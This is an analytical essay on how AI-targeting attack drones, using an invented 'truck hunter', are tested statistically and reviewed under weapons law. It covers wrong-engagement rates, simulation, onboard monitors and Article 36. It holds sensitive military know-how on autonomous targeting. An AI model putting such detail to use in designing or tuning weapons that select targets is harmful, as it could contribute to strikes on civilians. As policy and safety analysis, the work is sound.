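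The UK directive recommends collecting the final test pictures separately "where possible". But it also lets a developer split one collection into parts, as was done to get the truck hunter's 92 percent result. In that case, it recommends checking that each part has the same characteristics as the whole.

The cheapest way to check whether a detector picks wrong targets is to show it stored pictures. Testers can show it 5,000 buses, tractors and ambulances in an afternoon without endangering anyone. This test can't show whether the drone would hit anything, because the detector's output for one picture doesn't affect the next picture, as it would in flight. If the testers tell the developer which tractor pictures fooled the detector, and the developer trains on them, the next score on the same set will be too high. The US manual therefore says the independent test set should keep growing.

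### The compressed model on the drone's own computer

Next, the testers run the same pictures through the original model and the compressed one, with the compressed one on the truck hunter's own computer. Suppose the original finds 740 of 1,000 trucks and the compressed version finds 720. Although the total differs by only 20, 100 answers may have changed, because the compressed version may have missed 60 trucks that the original found and found 40 that the original missed. A person should look at those 100 pictures, because they show where the model is least stable. The Department of Defense manual recommends this kind of comparison, called differential testing.

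The same run gives realistic figures for speed and heat if the computer works for the full 25 minutes in its closed housing. The run can't show what happens when the drone acts on the detector's output.

### The simulator

In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, testers connect the real onboard computer to a simulator. The simulator generates what the camera would see, the computer returns a steering command, and the simulator moves the virtual drone and generates the next view. This lets a small tracking error grow from one frame to the next, as it could in flight. Testers can also repeat a scene a thousand times, changing one detail each time. They can include events that would be unsafe to stage with a real drone and real drivers, such as a van pulling alongside the target truck two seconds before impact or a bus stopping behind it.

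The drawn pictures are the weak point of simulated testing. JSP 936 warns that a model can pick up on different features of artificial data than a person would, so scenery that looks lifelike to an engineer may be far too easy for the detector. Testers can check this by replaying real flights in the simulator. If the truck hunter first recognized trucks at 350 meters in the real flight but at 600 meters in the simulator, the simulated hit rates are poor evidence of real performance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans specify in advance how much simulation the testers will use and how they will validate it.

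### Flights with an inert warhead

Flights on a test range expose the drone to conditions that a simulator leaves out or only imitates, such as vibration, wind and a dirty lens. The drone carries an inert warhead, which has the right weight but no explosive, so testers can measure how far from the aim point it struck and then recover the computer. Combat crews can rarely recover theirs. Jajcay's team found that warheads sometimes fail on the target, so testers have to test the fuze separately.

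A test range has few roads, and its targets are often the same wrecks in the same clearing, so ten flights there mostly show how the weapon performs in that clearing. Testers can collect many more cases by carrying a truck-hunting weapon's camera and computer on a piloted aircraft over roads with ordinary traffic, and recording what the software would have attacked. These flights don't test the last seconds of an attack, because the aircraft doesn't dive at the target.

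CNAS (2025) argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed aircraft do. This would allow more flights for the same money. The change makes sense for a drone with target lock, but the truck-hunting drone chooses its own target and could attack a truck driven by the range crew.

### Jamming, decoys and bystanders

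After mostly letting the drone do its job, the testers now try to make it fail. In its *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Dstl, the UK's defense laboratory, suggests that testers who find no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough". The testers cut the control link, feed the drone a false position, hide the trucks under nets and set plywood copies beside them. In some runs the road carries only civilian vehicles, and the drone passes only if it lands in its field without attacking.

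The buyer has to decide beforehand what the drone should do when it leaves its operating conditions. JSP 936 names two options, "fail safe" and "fail operational", which roughly mean stopping and carrying on. The directive requires safe behavior outside those conditions, and carrying on would be very hard to defend for a weapon that selects its own targets.

Failures often occur only when several conditions combine. Six factors with three settings each, such as light, traffic, camouflage, jamming, road surface and direction of approach, give 729 combinations, which is too many to fly. Testers can use combinatorial testing, another method in the US manual, to choose runs that cover the interactions systematically. As few as 12 flights can include every pair of settings. But 12 flights cover fewer than half of the 540 possible sets of three, so testers might miss a failure that occurs only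 at dusk, in heavy traffic, with a camouflage net over the truck. They can run all 729 combinations in the simulator, then fly the ones in which the weapon performed worst.

Even a well-chosen set of test flights can miss a rare wrong engagement. The number of repetitions needed to rule one out at a given confidence level is calculated separately.

### Ordinary operators

In the last stage of testing, soldiers with only the usual training use the weapon on realistic missions without help from the developers, because engineers know which actions cause problems and can avoid them. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm.

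Suppose the truck hunter's operator has a working link and can veto the weapon's choice of target. The testers could make the software mark a civilian van as the target in 20 of the missions and count the vetoes. If the operators veto 12 of the 20, the veto is a useful safeguard but far too weak to be the only one.

This stage would probably have caught the problems with the lock-on kits that Ukrainian units bought without training in 2024 and with the HX-2's awkward touch controls. It can't reproduce exhaustion or fear. Soldiers who know they are in a test may also watch the screen more closely than they would on their fortieth mission of the month.

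### What the official rules require

The American manual and the British directive, JSP 936, both cover most of this program, and the table shows how strongly they require each part. JSP 936 distinguishes between what staff must do and what they should do, and the table's entries follow that wording.

| Stage | US manual | UK directive |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Required | Required, including what the data should look like |
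| Unseen pictures | Required, and withheld from developers | Separate data required, separate collection recommended |
| Compressed model, real computer | Testers have to consider the effects of compression | Analysis of any difference in hardware required |
| Simulation | Required in the test plan, for rare and dangerous conditions | Validation of artificial data recommended |
| Enemy interference | Required, including attacks on the model itself | Required where the buyer can reasonably expect it |
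| Ordinary users | Required | Required, also after retraining |

The manual suits small detectors unusually well because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature. It also covers attacks that older test programs didn't need to consider, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training pictures.

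The cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that can't meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply later. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says that Britain still buys AI through an acquisition framework built for physical platforms.

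The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 03 Toolkits and Frameworks* criticizes developers for typically training and testing models on only a few curated datasets, isolated from real-world conditions. It proposes a ten-step process with a review and a testing period at the end of each phase. The advice is sound, but ministries are not required to follow it.

### Good guidance in the wrong place

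It is unclear whether a program office would find and use all this guidance. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, a set of rules for buying software quickly and in small steps. They took a hypothetical program in which AI combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human, and traced it through the planning documents that the pathway requires. For comparison, they did the same for an ordinary flight-planning program.

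One assessment rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent on each of five concerns. It rated the guidance explicit only on AI testing and partial on the other four, which included data rights and human oversight. The comparison program had much less trouble with the same rules, so the gaps the assessment found are mostly specific to AI.

The pathway's good rating for testing depends on a separate test framework and guidance from the Pentagon's chief AI office. These explain how to test performance that varies by chance and how to map the conditions in which a model works. The pathway's core rules require a test strategy but cover little of this. A program office that overlooks the framework and guidance may test the AI like ordinary software. For the truck hunter, that could mean setting a requirement such as "recognizes a truck at 400 meters" and marking it as met after one successful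 flight.

Lugo and Davis acknowledge that their study had only one rater, used an imaginary program, and covered only the planning phase. Their list of the principal documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which requires much of what they found missing from the core rules on testing, so the rules may be somewhat better than the study suggests. But if a specialist in defense acquisition can leave the manual off that list, a busy program office might overlook it too. There are many documents to keep track of, since engineers also have the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a second guidebook for autonomous systems.

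### Cards that travel with the weapon

A commander who receives the truck hunter won't read its test reports, so several proposals would put the essentials in a short standard document. A model card describes one trained model, including its intended use, how testers measured its performance and where it does badly. A system card describes the whole product. The truck hunter's model card might record that the model found 74 percent of trucks on an unfamiliar road in September. Its system card would also record that operators stopped only 12 of 20 wrong choices, and that nobody has tested the drone over snow.

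Britain has gone furthest with system cards. CETaS (2024), a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a template for national security AI that covers legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical matters. The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners now includes templates for both kinds of card, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary. In the US, Manual 5000.101 already requires test plans to include model cards, along with data cards for the datasets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a standard card that would show buyers the tests, training data and known failures before they award a contract.

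The card's weakness is that the supplier, who wants the sale, fills in much of it. CETaS therefore also proposed guidance on what counts as evidence, more money for staff who can judge the answers, and contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information. Without these measures, a supplier could write "tested in realistic conditions" after a dozen flights over one clearing. A useful card would give the number of flights, the place, the dates and the version of the model.

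### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101, oversees how the armed services test major weapons and reports on the results to Congress. According to DefenseScoop, it had 82 civilian and 12 military staff. In May 2025, six months after the manual was issued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, about half its previous size.

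Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the staff cuts by citing an internal review. The review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The salaries of 49 people can't account for that much, so most of the saving presumably comes from contractors and test support. That fits a news report of an 80 percent budget cut, cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

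The argument about speed is somewhat persuasive for weapons like the truck hunter. If a developer retrains the model every few weeks, the software will have been replaced by the time a year-long review is finished. Former senior officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that the cuts could get weapons into service faster.

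But they also warned that the Pentagon would lose critical independent oversight. Congress created the office because it feared that the services were not testing their own weapons adequately (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Warren argued that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths and waste taxpayers' money. A service that has promised a weapon by a certain date, whether a drone or a tank, has a reason to test it leniently.

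In June 2026, *Weapon Systems Testing*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, settled part of the dispute. It found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing for 173 weapon systems. The office lost many of the civilian officers who assess individual programs. The report shows that oversight has declined, but not that any particular weapon is worse as a result. Evidence of that may take years to appear.

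The effect on cheap drones is probably indirect, because the office concentrates on major programs and many small drones may never reach its oversight list. The manual matters more for these drones. Experts in testing AI have to keep it current, extend it to the kinds of AI it now excludes, and rule on exceptions for the systems on the list. The office now has fewer people to do this work.

### How Ukraine does it

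Ukraine approves new drones early and does most of the testing later, at the front. The Ministry of Defence checks that a drone does what its manufacturer states, gives it a NATO stock number (a step called codification) and authorizes it for use, after which the state can buy it in quantity. The process, which wartime rules have shortened, appears to focus on matters such as range, payload and resistance to jamming. The ministry doesn't seem to have published a limit on how often a drone may misidentify civilian vehicles. A drone may therefore be approved without ever being tested over a road where it should attack nothing.

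The units that use these weapons supply the rest of the evidence. The TFL-1 lock-on module succeeded less often in combat than in trials, and more trial flights on the same range would probably not have revealed the difference. Crews also complain directly to the developers, and their complaints have an effect, as they did with Helsing's HF-1.

However, this feedback is more likely to include missed targets than wrongful strikes. Ukraine's points scheme gives units credit for strikes they confirm on video, which they can exchange for more equipment. A crew that misses a truck earns no points, so it will tell the developer. If the drone hits a civilian van instead, the crew may not know, and if it does, it has a strong reason not to report it. Retraining on this feedback will make the weapon hit more often, but may not reduce wrongful strikes.

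### Is combat the best test?

Many buyers rate weapons on a readiness scale that runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. This gives some official support to defense companies that call their products combat-proven. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) criticizes the scale, whose designers had hardware in mind. A drone whose airframe has flown a thousand missions can be rated 9 even if its developer retrained the detector last week.

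Combat is better than any trial for two purposes. It shows whether the weapon usually hits, since no test range can reproduce a real enemy's jamming and a real crew's fatigue at the same time. It also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. Ukrainian soldiers, for example, flew over puddles and learned that some look like vehicles.

Combat is a poor test of what the weapon strikes by mistake, because a one-way drone usually destroys the evidence. Commanders also decide on which roads and in what weather to use the weapon, so a good record may reflect their care more than the quality of the software. By the time a mistaken strike is discovered this way, someone may already be dead, as in Zaporizhzhia.

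Armies can get some of the benefit of real use without letting the software decide what to attack. A unit could run the truck hunter's software on drones flown by human pilots, give it no control over the flight, and record which vehicle it would have attacked. If its choice differed from the pilot's on 30 of 500 missions, analysts could review the video of those 30, determine which choice was right, and add the pictures to the independent set. This would test the software against real camouflage, weather and civilian traffic without its mistakes hurting anyone. Only its steering in the final dive would remain untested, and testers can measure that on a range.

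## How many trials are enough?

Suppose the truck-hunting drone flies 20 times over a road with civilian traffic and never attacks anything it shouldn't. A drone that struck a civilian vehicle on one flight in ten, on average, would still have a 12 percent chance of completing all 20 flights without striking one. Showing that wrong engagements are rare takes hundreds or thousands of flights.

### The rule of three

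Call the true rate of wrong engagements p, so that each flight has a probability of 1 − p of passing without one. If the flights are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another, the probability of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced the clean record. By convention, a record stops being plausible when its probability falls below 5 percent, so the tester solves

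(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three and the resulting p the 95 percent upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications in more than 30 patients. For smaller numbers, the exact formula is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, uses it to get the limits for 20 and 50 trials in the table.

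| Clean flights | 95% upper limit on the rate | Wrong engagements in 10,000 flights at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a weapon's true rate of wrong engagements were above 1 percent, it would probably have made at least one in 300 flights. A weapon that made none therefore has an upper limit of 1 percent, but that limit isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

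One wrong engagement in the 300 flights raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. To bring the limit back to 1 percent despite that error, the tester needs about 470 flights. The tester has to decide on the longer test in advance, because adding flights after each error until the figure looks acceptable makes it too easy for a bad weapon to pass.

Requiring a perfect record also means often rejecting good weapons. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the buyer allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 flights without a wrong engagement. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a power analysis to plan trials for this kind of product, which limits the risk of rejecting a good product as well as the risk of accepting a bad one. By the standard formula, this weapon would need about 2,000 flights, with up to 12 wrong engagements allowed,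 to have about an 80 percent chance of passing. The plan is statistically sound, but I doubt many ministries would want to explain why they allowed up to 12 wrong engagements.

Hit rates are much cheaper to establish. Twenty hits in 20 flights put the true hit rate above 83 percent, according to *Physical AI*.

### A fleet shares its mistakes

At a rate of 1 percent, 10,000 weapons would produce about 100 wrong engagements. A test of 300 flights, which would be a large program for a cheap drone, can't rule out harm on that scale. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026, but nobody has published a wrong-engagement rate for them, so the 100 isn't an estimate of what they did.

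If the errors were independent, their total would usually fall between 80 and 120. But every drone in the fleet may carry the same model. If that model mistakes a certain type of bus for a military truck, the error won't appear until the drones are sent to a district that uses those buses, and then many drones will make it in the same week. A human pilot who confuses the two vehicles affects only that pilot's flights.

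### Every set of conditions needs its own flights

If the buyer wants to use the weapon over five kinds of terrain, in two kinds of light and against two types of target, there are 20 combinations to test. Showing a failure rate of no more than 1 percent in each takes 300 failure-free flights per combination, or 6,000 in all.

A tester who can run only 300 flights might spread them evenly, with 15 in each combination. If none of them produces a wrong engagement, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 percent overall but 18 percent for any one combination. Suppose the weapon makes wrong engagements only when hunting fuel tankers over snow at dusk, and does so on 10 percent of those flights. It would have a 21 percent chance of completing the 15 test flights in that combination without an error. A brigade that then used it to hunt tankers over snow every dusk would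 see a wrong engagement on about one flight in ten, despite the overall limit of 1 percent.

The overall figure therefore applies only if the mix of test flights resembles the mix of missions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* bases the number of tests on cases drawn at random from the expected conditions of use, and notes that a developer's existing test cases often follow a different distribution.

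Twenty combinations is also very few. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. Testers have to treat most of these as equivalent, for instance by assuming that a truck's color makes no difference, and they are sometimes wrong about which details matter. *Informing the Warfighter*, an article in the statistics magazine CHANCE, describes an American data link that worked in tests with two aircraft but often failed with the four that fly on a real mission. An air-launched decoy failed after crews stored it through rainstorms in Guam and water got into its fuel bladder. Repeating the earlier tests more times would not have revealed either fault.

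### Why half the alarms can be false

The mix of traffic matters as much as the weather. Take a detector that flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones, on a road with 20 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. It flags 19 of the military vehicles and 20 of the civilian ones, so only 49 percent of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (0.95 × military vehicles) ÷ (0.95 × military vehicles + 0.02 × civilian vehicles).

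| Civilian vehicles per military vehicle | Flags that are right, 2% false alarms | Flags that are right, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 50 | 49% | 95% |
| 200 | 19% | 83% |

If the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, and vehicles pass in random order, about half of its attacks on the 50-to-1 road will be against civilians. This would satisfy a contract that limited errors to 2 percent of civilian vehicles, but not one that limited them to 2 percent of attacks.

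Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even if the detector found every military vehicle, only half the vehicles it flagged on that road would be military. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 95 percent. To support a false alarm rate that low, testers need to run the detector on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Filming those vehicles from a piloted aircraft costs much less than flying 3,000 attacks. This test measures only the detector's errors, so testers still need to fly the weapon to see how the rest of it responds to them.

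### Thousands of frames can be one trial

A detector's results on successive video frames are closely correlated, so a developer can't count millions of processed frames as millions of tests. At 30 frames a second, a detector processes 600 frames in a 20-second approach to a parked van. All 600 show the same van, in the same light, through the same lens. If the detector gets the van right in one frame, it will very likely get it right in the next, and if it gets the van wrong, it will probably keep getting it wrong. Labeling the van correctly in every frame therefore doesn't justify the 0.5 percent limit that the rule of three would give for 600 independent trials.

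Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of frames and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for identical ones. With 600 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 2. The real correlation may well be higher.

Results from separate flights can also be correlated. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated. Three hundred flights in one week over one road, past the same parked cars, may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent flights. Rerunning an identical scene in a simulator adds no evidence if the software gives the same answer every time. A test report should therefore state the number of different roads, days, vehicles and crews as well as the number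 of flights.

### Ways to fly less

Few programs for cheap drones can pay for thousands of flights. A developer who retrains the model every month would have to fly 100 times a day without a failure to show that each version's failure rate is at most 0.1 percent. Several methods reduce the number of flights needed, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing flights.

Simulation is the obvious way to run many trials. If a hundred thousand varied simulated flights produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate in the simulator is 0.003 percent. That limit applies to real flights only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the real errors. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) cites a 2008 Pentagon advisory report which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but was unreliable on real data. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers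 should use simulation alongside live tests, not as a replacement for them.

In a sequential design, testers check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot control programs that needed up to 32 percent fewer trials. In tests for wrong engagements, a sequential design mostly saves flights on bad weapons, because a drone that attacks three buses in its first 20 flights can go straight back to the developer. Even a perfect weapon would still need about 300 clean flights, because any rule that accepted weapons sooner would give one that wrongly engages on 1 percent of flights more than a 5 percent chance of passing. Testers also have to choose the stopping rule before they start and keep the software the same throughout.

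Bayesian methods start from a prior, which describes how likely each error rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. If the tester treats what is known about an earlier version as equivalent to 200 clean flights, the new version needs only about 100 more. This assumes that retraining the model introduced no new mistakes, which the test is supposed to check.

Leaving out the earlier knowledge doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 300 flights without a failure, two common ones give upper limits of 1.0 and 0.64 percent on the failure rate. The paper recommends a prior that reflects all the available information over one chosen to be cautious. This is good advice for a tester with no stake in the answer, but when the manufacturer supplies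 the prior, the buyer should ask how many real flights it replaces.

Testers can compare an old and a new version with fewer trials by giving both the same scenes. In the earlier example of compression, the original detector found 740 of 1,000 trucks and the compressed one found 720. If each was tested on a different set of pictures, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30 percent of the time. If both were tested on the same pictures, the tester can look only at the 100 where their answers differ. The original was right on 60 of those and the compressed version on 40, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 5 percent of the time. This comparison shows which version is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

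A targeted search looks for the scenes in which the weapon is most likely to fail. It finds faults with far fewer flights than random testing, but the share of its flights that fail is not the failure rate in use. Suppose a search shows that the drone attacks a harvester on 8 of 40 flights at dusk, or 20 percent. If harvesters at dusk appear on 2 percent of missions, they add 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This calculation requires knowing how often the scene occurs, and it leaves out any kind of failure the search missed.

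The buyer can also restrict the weapon's use. Dropping 16 of the 20 combinations cuts the program from 6,000 flights to 1,200, and keeping the weapon off roads with heavy civilian traffic removes most of the false alarms. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the proper response to the difficulty of telling civilians from soldiers is to limit where and when the weapons are used, not to ban them generally. Such limits depend on commanders knowing when they are outside them and holding back. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a radar-homing missile will predictably hit the wrong thing if someone fires it where civilian transmitters are operating.

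Software can enforce some limits in flight. The Department of Defense guidebook allows weaker evidence about the autonomy itself if a validated monitor on board can intervene against unacceptable decisions. Suppose 300 clean flights without the monitor show that the weapon attempts a wrong attack on at most 1 percent of flights. The monitor then stops all of 30 staged wrong attacks, which shows that it misses at most 10 percent. Multiplying these two upper bounds gives 0.1 percent after 330 flights instead of 3,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism, so the result is slightly too cautious.

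Using a monitor to catch the detector's errors reduces the number of trials needed more than any other method, but the reduction depends on the monitor catching real errors as often as staged ones. If the monitor and detector use the same camera, fog or glare can cause both to fail at once. Even a monitor that only keeps the drone inside a set area has this weakness if the drone uses that camera to estimate its position.

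### Who sets the acceptable rate?

Statistics can show whether a weapon meets a 1 percent limit on its failure rate, but people must judge whether that limit is acceptable. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, but it lets each program's requirements process set the performance a model must reach. The people who set that standard may therefore be the ones who want the weapon in service.

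Officials could reasonably accept different error rates for different weapons. If each weapon engages once, a rate of 1 percent means about one wrong engagement in a fleet of 100 and about 100 in a fleet of 10,000. A wrong attack on an empty shed matters less than one on a bus, and a target about to fire on a city may justify more risk than a parked fuel truck. *New capabilities in warfare* notes that commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage partly by subjective judgment, and two honest officials could choose rates that differ by a factor of ten.

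CNAS warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, so a minimum mean average precision is not an adequate requirement. A usable requirement would give the highest acceptable number of wrong engagements per 1,000 flights in specified conditions, the confidence the test must reach, and the number of weapons the state expects to use. Officials should set the requirement before the trials, because afterward they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the weapon achieved.

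### Are human pilots a fair benchmark?

Many people would accept a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot, but the human error rate is seldom known. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline but notes that suitable standards may not exist or may not apply. One of the few published comparisons is for Maven, a US system that finds objects in satellite images. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports that the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and analysts studying satellite images work under different conditions from a tired pilot watching shaky video in the last ten seconds of a flight.

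Measuring the pilots' rate of wrong engagements takes as many flights as measuring the software's. If pilots make wrong engagements on 1 percent of flights and the software on 0.5 percent, a trial needs about 4,700 flights by each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to comparing machines with humans. People choose the road, prepare the drone and decide whether to launch, so the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. I think this is right, and it can make an autonomous weapon look better or worse than its error rate per flight suggests. A unit that halves that rate still makes twice as many wrong engagements if it launches four times as many drones, but only an eighth as many if it needs a quarter as many drones to destroy the same trucks. A buyer therefore needs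 the number of wrong engagements per target destroyed as well as per flight.

Running the software in the background on piloted drones would supply much of this evidence without extra flights, if analysts checked the pilots' choices as well as the software's. Checking the pilots' choices over a few thousand varied missions would give the human error rate needed for the benchmark.

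## Can a legal weapons review judge a trained model?

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before soldiers use it. A reviewer can judge a trained model, but only for the conditions in which testers have measured it. The decision will therefore often limit where and how soldiers may use the weapon.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 parties, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state must not field a weapon whose use would be unlawful in all circumstances, but it can field one with restrictions if the use would be unlawful only in some. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes for governments, says the reviewer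 needs to consider only normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

A state must review a new weapon when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. A ministry that develops its own drone should therefore start the review at the design stage and repeat it as the design changes. A ministry that buys one must do its own review before signing the contract and can't rely on the manufacturer's word or another government's approval. A weapon also counts as new if it is new only to the buyer, or if a change alters what it does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives an example of a change that needs no new review, in which a drone is made smaller and lighter to save fuel.

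A state would have to review the lock-on modules that Ukrainian units add to their drones, even though the modules contain no explosive. Buchan reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland treat a missile's targeting sensor as part of the missile system. The module also changes what the drone can do. The case for reviewing visual navigation software is less clear, because Buchan excludes software that only helps military aircraft navigate. But on a one-way drone, navigation software helps determine where the warhead explodes, so excluding it would be hard to justify.

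### The reviewer's questions

The reviewer first looks for a treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts this kind of weapon, as rules do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. No such rule covers autonomous drones as a class. But a drone that landed beside a path and exploded when a person came near might count as an anti-personnel mine, which many states have banned.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. One prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A neural network doesn't affect this, because it doesn't change the wounds the warhead causes. Another prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. This rule is the difficult one to apply to a trained model. The reviewer also has to consider whether the weapon would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage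 to the environment. A field polluted by a burning fuel tanker is very unlikely to reach this threshold.

For weapons that no existing rule covers, Lawand adds a final test based on "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from the Martens clause, which has been in treaties since 1899. If the clause is an independent test, a reviewer could use it to reject a machine that chooses which people to kill, however accurate the machine is. Buchan argues that state practice supports a weaker reading, in which the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

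States can add to the list. Britain and Norway consider how the law is likely to develop, so that they don't buy a weapon that a treaty may soon prohibit. The reviewer also has to apply any other international law that binds the state, such as human rights law.

### Why the rules of attack belong in the review

Commanders usually apply three further rules in the field, case by case. The first is distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at that time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a civilian bus carrying soldiers qualifies by its use until it returns to civilian service.

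Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. In a weapon that selects its own targets, the confidence threshold effectively determines how much doubt is enough to hold fire, and no legal rule sets that threshold.

Distinction also protects soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one preparing to fire. Some targeting kits in Ukraine recognize infantry, so a reviewer would need to know how such a kit responds to raised hands and to people lying on the ground.

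The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. Attackers must also call off the attack if they learn that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

When the weapon is a rifle, a reviewer can leave most of this to the commander. When software selects the target, the commander has to apply these rules before launch. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, and the commander must make sure that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. Commanders can't do that without knowing how often the software mistakes a bus for a military truck, and they can't measure that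 at the front. Testers have to measure it, and the state can insist on this during the review. Lawand recommends that reviewers have the power to order tests, which would let a lawyer who receives only a mean average precision score send the file back for more testing.

### Two versions of one drone

The invented truck hunter, with its 25-minute search for two models of military truck, has two versions. In one, an operator locks on to a truck in the video. In the other, the software selects the truck within a marked area along the road. Both versions carry the same warhead, so the review's answers on specific bans, suffering and the environment are the same, but its other answers need different test results for each version.

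| What the reviewer must establish | Test results for target lock | Test results for target selection |
|---|---|---|
| The drone strikes a military objective | What operators recognize in the video at each distance; how often the drone hits the vehicle they chose | False alarms for each type of civilian vehicle; flights over roads with no military trucks |
| Harm to civilians nearby is not excessive | The warhead's danger radius; the time from lock to impact | The danger radius; the largest position error; homes and traffic along the whole road |
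| Someone or something can stop the attack | How often operators notice a mistake while the link still works | How often the software holds fire near bystanders; whether it disarms on time under jamming |

Suppose operators correctly tell military trucks from civilian ones in 97 of 100 test videos filmed at 300 meters, but in only 70 of 100 at 800 meters. The reviewer could approve target lock on the condition that it is used only up to 300 meters. At 100 km/h, the drone takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 150 meters. A second condition could require the operator to check 150 meters of road in each direction from the truck before locking on. A third could require the drone to break off if its tracker loses the truck, rather than search for a similar object. With these conditions, the lock version would probably pass.

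The version that selects its own targets is harder to approve. Its buyer specified traffic of up to 300 civilian vehicles an hour, so it could encounter 125 in 25 minutes. The table gives the chance that it strikes a civilian vehicle, assuming that no military truck appears, that its errors are independent and that it attacks the first vehicle it flags.

| Civilian vehicles seen on one mission | Chance of a wrong strike, 2% false alarms | Chance of a wrong strike, 0.1% false alarms |
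|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 125 | 92% | 12% |

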